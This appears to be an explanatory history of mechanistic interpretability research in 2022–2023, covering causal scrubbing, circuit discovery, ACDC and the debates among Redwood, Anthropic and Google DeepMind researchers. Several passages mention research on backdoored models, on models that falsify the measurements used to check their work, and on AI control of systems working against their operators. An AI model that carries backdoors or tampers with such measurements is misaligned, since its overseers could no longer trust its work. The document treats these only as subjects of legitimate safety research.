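The team never claimed that a high score proves an explanation right. One reason is that explanations get the same score if they divide the data into the same sets of interchangeable inputs, so the test cannot separate two properties that always occur together. Properties that usually occur together are nearly as hard to separate. In the parentheses model, the team first assumed that two of the heads only compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This explanation recovered 88%, and the score alone did not show that the heads also check the first character.

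Errors in an explanation can also cancel. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which are heads that lower the score of the correct name. An explanation that omits them overestimates how much the other heads achieve, which can hide the omission of a helpful component. If one omission raises the logit difference by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the average will match the model's exactly.

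Scrubbing can remove errors that the real model makes. Suppose two parts of the model each add noise to the output, with variance σ² and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total is then 3σ². If the two parts are unrelated under the explanation being tested, the test takes their activations from different inputs, which removes the correlation and lowers the variance to 2σ². The scrubbed model then makes smaller errors than the real one, and the explanation scores better because it omits the correlation.

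Very specific hypotheses can be hard to test because too few texts match them. To test the claim that a component depends on one first name at three particular positions and one surname at three others, a researcher needs a second text with the same names in the same places. A large collection of web text may contain only one such text, in which case the swap replaces an activation with itself and the claim goes untested. Properties that vary continuously raise a similar difficulty, because the method allows swaps only between inputs that match exactly.

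The team proposed catching explanations that omit something important by letting an adversary add whichever details to a hypothesis would change its score most. An explanation that already covers every important mechanism should still score well. This would make the test more reliable, but it would also require a still more complete explanation.

Middling scores were also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, a team member commented on Redwood Research's post that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The lower scores might mean that the explanations were right apart from many minor factors, or that they were too incomplete to be useful, and the commenter could not tell which. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing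 inputs that fool the model. *Interpretability Science*, a blog post on statistical methods for the field, adds that to interpret a single result, researchers need something to compare it with and need to know how the measure is distributed. The team compared averages because a full match on every input would require explaining the model's noise as well, but an average can hide a lot of variation, as the spread in Variengien's results shows.

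Causal scrubbing had mainly exposed what circuit explanations left out, but later tests also found connections that could probably be removed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned the idea of a circuit into formal hypotheses and applied statistical tests to six published circuits. One, which completes Python documentation, passed the test of whether all its parts are necessary. Two others approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed.

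Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that he thought people avoided the method because it was a nuisance to implement and made their explanations look bad. He also thought the field was not very interested in checking whether its explanations were faithful. Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing on many very small models with decent success, and that a published explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Both accounts can be true because Shlegeris was mainly concerned with larger models. A third commenter liked the method but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a legitimate circuit.

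### How much an explanation has to explain

That worry became the main dispute in the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had both worked on causal scrubbing, argued for a very high standard. Neel Nanda argued that partial explanations are valuable.

Shlegeris claimed that induction heads do not exist, in the sense that no heads are well explained by saying they do induction. He said that explanation might cover less than 1% of what is going on, by his preferred measure. Nanda thought this was much too low and proposed a test: replace the heads with a short program that does strict induction, and see how much of the loss this recovers compared with replacing their output with its average. Shlegeris guessed 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought this was about right, given the causal scrubbing results. The published score for the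 standard account was 35%, for one small model on selected tokens.

As with the French neuron, Nanda's point was that models contain recognisable structure, in this case a mechanism that recurs in models of up to 13 billion parameters. He did not claim that these heads only do induction, and he listed several variants, including matches on longer sequences.

Nanda offered the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small, with its score of about 77%, as the best example of explaining a component on ordinary text. The researchers also had a more specific account of how the head decides where to attend, but the score fell to 30–40% when they kept only the part of the head's query that this account called for. In support of this example, Nanda recalled that when they looked through cases where the head helped most, they mostly found variants of copy suppression, such as words that the tokeniser had split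 differently. Shlegeris answered that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be closer to "many nines of reliability".

Greenblatt argued for a figure of around 99% because a weak model already achieves most of a strong model's performance. Suppose, for illustration, that an uninformative baseline has a loss of 7.0, a weak model 3.0 and a strong model 2.0. The weak model recovers 4.0 / 5.0, or 80%, of the strong model's advantage over the baseline. An explanation of the strong model that recovers 80% might therefore cover only what the weak model can also do, such as basic grammar, and nothing that makes the strong model more capable or more dangerous. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, which he said he should double-check, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would leave performance no better than GPT-3.5's.

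Nanda called this a compelling point and gave two replies. The first was that the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably lie in a few places where one model is right and the other wrong, rather than in a slight improvement everywhere. If so, a researcher could study those places directly, and her score on text in general would matter less. In the comments, Arthur Conmy made a similar point about dictionary methods. Greenblatt agreed that if GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4 on some task, explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance there would show something new. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text.

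The second reply was that ablation itself does damage. Replacing an activation with an average can disturb the rescaling that a model applies between layers, and replacing it with one from another input can bring in strange information. Two heads may also partly cancel each other, so that changing one upsets the balance. Some of the missing performance may come from the test rather than a mistake in the explanation. Shlegeris asked why anyone should assume this when the explanation could be wrong. John Wentworth, commenting on the copy suppression result, suggested replacing the part of the query that the explanation treats as irrelevant with random noise of the usual size, instead of deleting it. If the score recovered, the deletion would have caused the loss.

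The induction experiments used the same kind of replacement throughout, and the score still rose from 35% to 86% as missing mechanisms were added to the explanation. Most of the original shortfall therefore seems to have come from the explanation rather than the replacements. The evidence is not conclusive, because a hypothesis that includes more of the model leaves less of it to disturb, which could also raise the score.

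Nanda expected models to consist largely of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, so he thought reaching 99% would be extraordinary. He said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced that it needed to reach that figure. In the comments, Rohin Shah, who otherwise defended circuit research, also said that it does not reach 99% with reasonably small circuits, even on single behaviours.

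The right standard depends on the purpose. Nanda himself agreed that a researcher who wants to rule out deception by listing everything in a model would need to explain something like 99.9%, since the dangerous part could be in whatever she left unexplained. Researchers don't need to reach a fixed percentage to learn that models copy, suppress and match patterns, or to find a mechanism that helps predict a model's mistakes. But they then have to show in some other way that a partial explanation is useful.

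Shlegeris proposed such a test, in which researchers would choose a task that a large model does far better than a small one and produce an explanation that recovers 80% of the difference. He expected the attempt to fail, and Greenblatt thought it was much harder than anything the field had done. Nanda thought multiple-choice questions might make it feasible, since large models do much better on them, but he was not very optimistic either. He also agreed with Shlegeris that finding a small set of components that preserved the performance would not be enough, because researchers would still have to work out what each one represents.

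## Attempts to extend circuit analysis to more behaviours and larger models

By early 2023, researchers had traced circuits for only a handful of behaviours, nearly all in small models. To support claims about the models people use, they would have to explain many more behaviours in much larger networks. This was difficult because each new behaviour took a lot of skilled work to explain, large models have thousands of components to search, and much of what a language model does may be less orderly than the tasks researchers had picked.

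### Modular addition and "greater than"

On the right task, the method could work very well. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. The networks turn each number into an angle, so that adding becomes rotating around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2. The networks work with the sines and cosines of these angles and combine them through identities such as

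cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

This also helped explain grokking, in which a network does well only on its training examples for a long time and then suddenly starts getting new ones right. Because Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the circuit, and finally removed the memorised answers. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers used the competition between memorising and the general rule to predict and then confirm new effects, including that a network can lose the general rule and go back to memorising.

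Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid two-digit endings from that of the valid ones. This score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 such sentences.

In the altered sentences, the start year always ended in 01. A component that normally raises the scores of years above 32 will then raise the scores of all years above 01, causing errors that researchers can trace. Using path patching, the team found seven attention heads that pick up the start year and four late MLP layers that mostly raise the scores of later years. When the team fed the altered sentences to everything outside the circuit, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they fed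 the altered sentences only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones.

This test replaced activations with those from another sentence. The indirect object circuit had scored lower under that kind of replacement. Hanna and colleagues' circuit also included MLPs, which the indirect object circuit had left out, but it treated each MLP layer of 3,072 neurons as a single part. They found that the same circuit was active on related tasks, but they did not think it amounted to full mathematical competence and placed it somewhere between memorising and generalising.

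### Automating the search

Researchers still had to start again for each new circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. A researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that produce it and chooses a metric to measure it. She decides how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then she runs many patching experiments to remove the parts that the behaviour does not need. Finally, she works out what each remaining part does.

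The team automated the patching experiments. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections between components. The researcher supplies ordinary prompts, matching altered prompts on which the behaviour does not arise, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Keep every edge at first, and save the model's activations on the altered prompts.
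2. Start at the output and take one of the edges leading into it. Replace what that edge carries with its value from the altered prompt.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with the full model's. If the replacement has widened the gap by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat this for every other edge into the same component, then move back to the next component, and continue until reaching the input.

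The gap is the KL divergence D, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. If G is the full model and H is what remains of it, the algorithm removes edge e when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

A high threshold produces a small circuit, and a low one produces a larger circuit that matches the model more closely.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the circuit. On indirect object identification, an eight-minute run on one GPU returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. ACDC also improved on the manual work for a circuit that completes Python documentation. It showed where to connect a head that researchers had added to improve performance, and it left out two heads that were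 irrelevant on the prompts used.

To measure overall agreement, the team varied the threshold and calculated how well ACDC separated the edges in each hand-traced circuit from the rest. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | KL divergence, activations from altered prompts | Task's own score, activations from altered prompts | KL divergence, activations set to zero |
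|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

ACDC beat two older pruning methods, which the team had adapted for comparison, when it used the settings in the first column. With other reasonable settings, it sometimes did little better than guessing. The team also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that had been compiled from written programs, so their circuits were known exactly. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from altered inputs. No setting was best in every case, and a researcher studying a new behaviour has no hand-traced circuit to help her choose one.

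The run that returned nine heads missed the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. A run with a much lower threshold found them, but its circuit of 443 edges also contained many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Some of these may be mistakes by the algorithm, and others may be parts that people had overlooked. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the hand-traced circuits were not a fully reliable standard.

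ACDC still required people to choose a behaviour, write prompts that differed from the originals in the right way, and explain what each surviving part did. Their choice of graph also limited what they could learn. In the Python circuit, one head does two jobs at different token positions. The team had not separated positions in the graph because doing so would have made the experiments much slower, so ACDC could not distinguish the two jobs.

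Later methods mostly made the search faster. ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is slow in large models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and applies this to a model with 13 billion parameters, about 100 times the usual size for automated methods. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of every edge from just two forward passes and one backward pass, but its linear approximation can miss important interactions between components, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025).

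ACDC, the slower search, has therefore stayed in use. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found by a refined version of edge attribution patching recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. ACDC still needs pairs of ordinary and altered inputs.

### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

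*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) applied manual circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The team studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D, a task smaller models could not do. On a standard set of exam questions, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. The smaller model scored 32% when the team tested it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seemed to have some of the knowledge but to lack the ability to match an answer to its letter.

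The team studied only how Chinchilla selects the letter of the correct answer, not how it determines which answer is correct. They began with logit attribution, which relies on the residual stream being a sum. If the final rescaling is held fixed, multiplying each component's output by the unembedding matrix gives its direct contribution to each letter's score, so a single run covers every component. Of the 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When the team patched the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

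The most interesting attention heads, which the team called correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that label to the output. But each label comes before its answer text, so the label's position cannot hold information about that text. The team found earlier heads that collect information from the right answer's text and bring it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

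Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all also worked on a much larger model. But the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when the team patched them individually, and nobody had a satisfying explanation. Backup components like those in GPT-2 small may have distorted some of the measurements.

The team had more trouble explaining what information the correct letter heads use. They found that they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on the exam questions. In that small space, the keys for the four letters sat at the corners of a tetrahedron. The team guessed that the space represented an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts:

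- Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between answers made little difference.
- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

Position in the list therefore explained only part of the heads' behaviour, which also depended on the particular letters. The team could describe a head in a few lines of code with a variable named "item number", but that name was only roughly right and did not let them predict what the head would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. A more exact description meant going back to the vectors and matrices, which are much harder to reason about.

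The failure had little to do with size, since a head in GPT-2 small could have the same mixture of general and specific behaviour. But the study provides only limited evidence that circuit analysis works in large models. The team explained mainly the last stage of one task, which they had chosen partly because it is algorithmic, and they treated each MLP layer as a single unit. They called the manual work very labour-intensive and wanted more of it automated, although they could not have used ACDC to work out what the three dimensions meant.

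### How small models choose between "is" and "was"

It is harder to document how orderly a model's ordinary behaviour is. One direct attempt to find out was never published, but Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris described it from memory in a Redwood Research podcast. Around 2022, Greenblatt studied how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word is "is" or "was".

Shlegeris said they studied the choice between "is" and "was" because it was closer to a random sample of what a model does than the tasks in most circuit studies, and because it accounts for a relatively large part of the model's loss. Almost anything in the preceding text can be relevant to the choice.

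Greenblatt rewrote each model as a sum of terms. First-order terms capture the separate effect of each word, second-order terms capture the effect of pairs of words, and so on. He read large amounts of web text to work out what the terms did. He remembered finding a great many small heuristics. Some gave a word more weight if it had a capital letter, and others subtracted part of what the first-order terms had added. He found no simple way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics other than training another model.

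Nobody outside the project can check this. Greenblatt said he could no longer remember all the heuristics, and that he had done many things that now seemed unwise. The higher-order terms took a great deal of compute, so he made most progress on models built to be easier to decompose. He was also unsure whether his terms were the right units, and a poor choice of units could make an orderly process look messy. He thought larger models would mostly be no easier to explain, but acknowledged that the results might not fully carry over.

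He concluded more generally that if patching a component changes the model's answer, the component helps produce that answer, but a long tail of other mechanisms may together matter more.

Shlegeris suspected that transformers may have no tidy level of description above the raw mathematics. Proteins are useful units in biology because their parts interact far more with each other than with the rest of the cell, but he saw no reason for a transformer's activations to form similar clusters. If he is right, any higher-level description will lose a lot of information.

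### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) reported a failure in much more detail. They wanted to explain how MLP neurons recall facts. Superposition seemed likely there because there are always more facts to learn, so a model benefits from packing them tightly. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

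The team succeeded in the first part, reducing the problem to five early MLP layers that receive the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. A linear readout of these layers' output gave the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

The layers cannot just add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that says nothing about someone called Michael Duncan. The network has to detect the combination, which a single neuron could do by computing

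ReLU(first name is Michael + surname is Jordan − 1)

where each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With one such neuron for each athlete, the layers would be easy to read. The team's first hypothesis allowed for superposition. Each neuron would detect several athletes directly from their names and output everything the model knows about them. Because every athlete would activate a different set of neurons, the right facts would add up and the errors would largely cancel.

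In a later post, the Google DeepMind team described tests that counted against the idea that every neuron worked directly from the athletes' names. If that were true, the layers would not need each other's output, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about an athlete. But when the team ablated one neuron at a time and measured the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan, it found almost no correlation between the effects on different facts.

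For the third test, they measured how far a neuron responds to a full name beyond what the two parts would predict:

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation. A neuron that simply adds the names has an excess of 0, while one that fires only for the combination has an excess of 1. Under the first hypothesis, the neurons that act directly on the answer should create this excess themselves. Typically, they accounted for only about 23% of it, so much of the work had happened in earlier neurons.

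Under the second hypothesis, early layers would scramble each full name into a vector unrelated to any other, and later layers would look up the sport for that vector. If so, a probe should read the sport from the early layers no better than from the names alone, and then improve suddenly. Its accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly, though with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5, which ruled out the strict version. The team thought a looser version might be partly true, but found it extremely hard to test.

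There was one readable neuron, in layer 5, that was good at telling baseball players from other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also fired on the word "External" in "External links", so it was probably polysemantic, even though its role among the athletes was fairly clear.

After six or seven person-months, the team essentially gave up on explaining the lookup. They doubted that sparse autoencoders would have solved the problem, because sparse autoencoders help show what activations represent, and the team wanted to know how the weights compute those representations.

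Their explanation for the failure also fits the successes with arithmetic. Modular addition follows a rule, so a network that has learned the rule is likely to represent intermediate quantities, such as the angle of the sum, that researchers can look for. A network that memorises pairs with no rule connecting them, such as Tim Duncan and basketball, may need no meaningful intermediate steps, and training can spread the pairs across its neurons in any arrangement that gives the right answers. The team did not claim to have proved this, and said they were far from ruling out a readable mechanism.

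If they are right, clean results on algorithmic tasks are a poor guide to how easily researchers will explain behaviour that rests on memorised facts, and language models rely heavily on both algorithms and memorised facts. The team took their lack of progress as evidence against reverse-engineering everything in a model. They still thought circuit analysis could be useful if researchers treated the early layers as a lookup table and studied what later layers do with the facts. That approach would help less with the choice between "is" and "was" if Greenblatt's recollection is accurate, because there the many small heuristics determine the choice directly.

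## How researchers responded in 2022 and 2023

After failing to explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport, the Google DeepMind team narrowed its goals but stayed in interpretability. By then, Redwood Research, which had traced the indirect object circuit and built the strictest test of such circuits, had mostly left the field, and Anthropic had turned to dictionary learning. The three groups knew many of the same results, so those results alone do not explain their different choices.

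### Redwood Research withdraws

In a Redwood Research podcast recorded years later, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt said that Redwood took up interpretability after Anthropic researchers shared the unpublished work that became *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Shlegeris had thought the subject was promising and suited his skill at inventing mathematical concepts. He had also urged the team studying indirect object identification to find the biggest circuit ever. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues presented the result as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible.

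Within weeks, Redwood's leaders were much less confident. The causal scrubbing team had tested several explanations that people had proposed over the years, and Shlegeris remembers the scores as "pretty unimpressive". The scores shocked him and his colleagues, who had believed that some of these explanations were good. Greenblatt's unpublished study of "is" and "was" also gave reason to be less confident.

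In December 2022 Redwood was running a bootcamp called REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, which brought in 30 to 50 junior researchers to apply its methods. During a week's break, Shlegeris wondered whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He grew more and more sceptical as he thought about what it means to understand a model and what to conclude from scores that looked poor at face value. His account mentions no new experiment. Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before the bootcamp began. By the end of March 2023, outside observers were reporting that Redwood was moving away from circuit work and did not intend to pursue it beyond the next six months.

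Greenblatt also felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature". He and his colleagues had thought from the published papers that researchers understood models better, and had tested their hypotheses more rigorously, than was true. He said some papers had specific flaws and others left too favourable an impression. He acknowledged that Redwood's staff may not have read the papers carefully enough.

Some independent evidence supports this complaint. ICLR reviewers had found overstated claims in Redwood's own indirect object paper. The Anthropic researchers whose guesses were close to Redwood's low induction score also seem to have known about gaps that were hard to see from the papers.

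### Simpler methods often did as well

Redwood also asked what people would do with an explanation. Its researchers looked for problems that nobody could solve without using a model's internals, then considered which project to try first on each. Often, that project did not require an explanation that a person could understand.

Around early 2023, some researchers worked on detecting backdoors while a model is running. Backdoors are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The researchers began with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines did better. Simple methods also did better than the researchers expected on a benchmark for measurement tampering, in which a model falsifies the measurements people use to check its work.

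This objection is separate from the low scrubbing scores, because even a complete explanation of a model might be unnecessary for catching a backdoor. It is unclear how far the objection extends, since some of the simple methods may have won because the tests were easy. Greenblatt pointed out that without very good benchmarks, researchers will struggle to show that a complicated method beats a simple one.

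The disagreement came up again over Anthropic's later auditing experiments, in which one team deliberately gives a model a flaw and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams found the flaw and that some made productive use of interpretability tools. Greenblatt replies that they used these tools mainly to notice which individual features were active, and that much weaker tools that are quick to develop would plausibly have been enough.

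### What Shlegeris and Greenblatt concluded

Greenblatt later suggested it would have been reasonable to "not do interpretability", and Shlegeris agreed. Shlegeris said in the Redwood Research podcast that they should have spent more time working out how AI development might go and what a safety plan would need.

That is partly a judgement about Redwood. Shlegeris thinks the organisation does its best work on messy situations, where a company is moving fast and has few resources for safety. Ambitious interpretability aims to avoid such trade-offs, since a perfect view of a model's thinking would show whether it was plotting against its developers. Redwood next worked mainly on AI control, the study of how to prevent or detect harmful actions by an AI system even if it is working against the people who run it. Two or three people completed the first control study in about four months.

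Both men also blamed their own research habits. Greenblatt said they had been bad at deciding what to try first and when to give up, and that he had spent too long on infrastructure for one approach. Shlegeris thought they should have acted like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, testing simple hypotheses directly and reporting what they found. In 2023, outside critics had blamed Redwood's shortage of senior machine learning researchers and said many bootcamp projects failed for lack of mentorship.

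If a better-run programme could have got further, Redwood's decision to leave is weaker evidence about the field than its published scores. Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt rejects the work entirely. Shlegeris now thinks interpretability research is worthwhile for reasons other than the original ones, and Greenblatt wonders whether Redwood has become too reluctant to attempt ambitious projects.

Several people who had worked on Redwood's circuit research stayed in the field after the organisation moved on to other work. Arthur Conmy helped automate circuit search, and Alexandre Variengien helped trace the greater-than circuit. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill had both helped develop causal scrubbing, and in January 2025 they and Conmy co-wrote the survey with Sharkey and others.

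### Neel Nanda and the value of partial results

Nanda stayed in interpretability and defended the value of partial explanations. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called "mechanistic interpretability" "annoyingly fuzzy" to define. He began with Anthropic's 2021 comparison to a compiled program.

By December, in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, he basically agreed with the sceptics that the work was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. But he was reluctant to call it very far from useful, because the future of a young field is uncertain. He also asked whether researchers need a detailed argument connecting their work to safer AI, or might reasonably follow something that seems promising and change course based on their results.

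The sceptics wanted either measurable improvement on some useful task or a clear argument that the research would eventually become useful, though they did not insist on a detailed plan. They still called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some of the available resources.

The two sides agreed on a good deal, and much of their dispute came from what each compared the results with. Nanda compared them with the possibility that models were a complete mess, which induction heads and the French neuron had convinced him was false. Redwood's researchers had hoped to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", and could not. Shlegeris attributed some of the difference to temperament, saying that Nanda wants papers that show something good happening, whereas he and Greenblatt keep returning to the original goal. Greenblatt gave an example of such a goal from a post by the AI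 safety researcher Evan Hubinger about Chris Olah's views, which discussed turning entire models into understandable code. Greenblatt wondered whether the field had given up on that without announcing it.

### Two votes on the indirect object paper

LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, holds an annual review in which users vote on older posts. Around the start of 2024, two researchers who knew the indirect object work well reviewed it. Nanda gave it a 9, the highest possible vote, and Lawrence Chan gave it a 4, also a positive vote. Chan had worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood, studied modular addition with Nanda, and helped the indirect object team answer its peer reviewers.

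Nanda valued the paper partly for its odd findings, such as backup heads and negative heads. A single well-documented example is enough to show that such heads exist, and the negative heads led directly to the work on copy suppression. He also thought patching was less satisfying than reading an algorithm off the weights, but much easier to use on large models, as the Chinchilla study had shown.

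Chan agreed that the paper had shown patching could find circuits in a real language model, and he credited it with inspiring much further work that was valuable overall. But he thought that famous studies of tidy, algorithmic tasks might have drawn researchers' attention away from the loose heuristics and memorised patterns that models also use. He also shared Greenblatt's concern that an explanation can recover a high percentage of the loss and still perform no better than a far smaller model.

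The two reviewers' opinions were closer than their votes. Nanda, who gave the higher vote, also wrote that searching for more circuits of this kind was reaching diminishing returns, though he would still have liked a collection of at least ten.

### Anthropic and the case for better units

In May 2023, Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2020 circuits project and then co-founded Anthropic, published the essay *Interpretability Dreams*. He treated superposition as the main obstacle and described what he hoped might become possible once researchers overcame it.

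Amodei later gave a similar history, in which the difficulty of interpreting neurons that mixed several concepts "blocked progress for a while", until Anthropic's researchers and others found that sparse autoencoders could pick out cleaner concepts.

Amodei, who is optimistic about the field, directly acknowledges a stall, but only in work on neurons. He does not mention frustration with hand-built circuits as a reason for the change. His essay also argues for more investment in interpretability, which Anthropic hopes will give it a commercial advantage. A story of an obstacle followed by a breakthrough suits that argument, although researchers' own complaints about neurons from 2021 and 2022 support his account of the obstacle.

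Redwood and Anthropic had different ideas about why circuits looked messy. If a model performs an orderly computation but spreads it across polysemantic units, better units should make the computation easier to follow. If the model instead uses a vast number of small heuristics, better units may only give researchers a clearer list of them, which could still be too long to understand.

In the *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* dialogue, Nanda argued that even if models looked like a mess, the cause might be superposition in neurons and attention heads, and very good sparse autoencoders might clear up some of it. The sceptical reply was that this position is coherent but needs its own justification, because anyone who takes it has admitted that the existing results are unacceptably bad and cannot also cite them as the reason for confidence. Nanda agreed that he would be surprised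 if sparse autoencoders reached the precision his opponents wanted.

The sceptics said that recent results from dictionary learning had made them somewhat more hopeful overall, but that interpretability research still explained too little of what models do.

### Criticism from outside the circuits groups

Other critics cared more about whether an explanation was useful than whether it was complete. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, called existing interpretability research largely unproductive. It urged researchers to build tools that help engineers diagnose and debug models, and to compare those tools on shared benchmarks.

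Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, developed the argument in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He objected that mechanistic studies relied too heavily on toy problems and hand-picked examples, and had produced few tools that could compete with other methods. He also doubted that the work would scale as long as people had to think of each explanation themselves. Redwood's backdoor project, in which simple baselines performed best, is the kind of comparison Casper wanted researchers to make more often.

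In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through the ways people expected interpretability to make AI safer, such as checking a model for deception, and argued that in nearly every case it either would not work or was not the best approach. He concluded that the AI safety community was putting too much effort into interpretability.

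One of the sceptics in the *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* dialogue had considered writing something similar to Segerie's post, but dropped the idea after reading it. The sceptic still thought Segerie had moved too quickly from pessimism about reverse-engineering to pessimism about every use of a model's internals, including much less ambitious ones. The sceptic also thought Segerie had failed to make clear that a very speculative line of research can deserve some resources even if nobody can yet explain how it will lead to useful results.

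Nanda generally responded to demands for usefulness by proposing that researchers take a real problem, such as why models make things up or why people can trick them into answering harmful requests, and test whether understanding the mechanism helps to fix it. This accepts much of the engineers' standard. Casper also took part in the field's debates, and later co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems* survey with Nanda, Conmy, several Anthropic researchers and others.

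### The alternatives to neurons and hand-built circuits

Researchers who had lost confidence in the older methods could do several things, and these addressed different difficulties:

| Response | Example | Difficulty it addressed | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave interpretability | Redwood's move to AI control | Incomplete explanations with uncertain uses | How models work |
| Automate circuit search | ACDC, 2023 | The labour of finding each circuit | What each part of the circuit does |
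| Change the architecture | Softmax linear units, 2022 | Polysemantic neurons | Features that the new design hid or still mixed |
| Study high-level representations | Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | The distance from small parts to overall behaviour | How the model computes the representation |
| Learn a dictionary | Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Polysemantic neurons | How features work together |

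Researchers frustrated with circuit analysis had no particular reason to choose dictionary learning. A faster search for circuits reduced the labour more directly, and a dictionary does not by itself show how a model carries out a task. Those who wanted to interpret an MLP layer had fewer options, because Anthropic had already tried changing the architecture and found that this did not remove the problem.

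The fourth response was to stop building explanations from small parts. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues compared a model's activations on contrasting inputs, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest. They looked for a direction that separated the two, then pushed the activations along it to change the model's behaviour. A researcher can do this without knowing which heads or neurons produced the direction.

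*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which Burns, Ye and colleagues published in December 2022, shows both the appeal and the main weakness of this approach. They turned each question into two statements, one for each possible answer, and trained a linear probe on the model's activations without labels showing which answers were right. Training favored probabilities that were confident and consistent with each other, so that if the probe rated one statement likely to be true, it rated the other unlikely.

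Across a range of datasets, the probe was on average about 4% more accurate than asking the model directly. Chan had expected the method to fail, and its success helped convince him that researchers should try the simplest thing first. Shlegeris and Greenblatt reached the same conclusion from their own projects around the same time.

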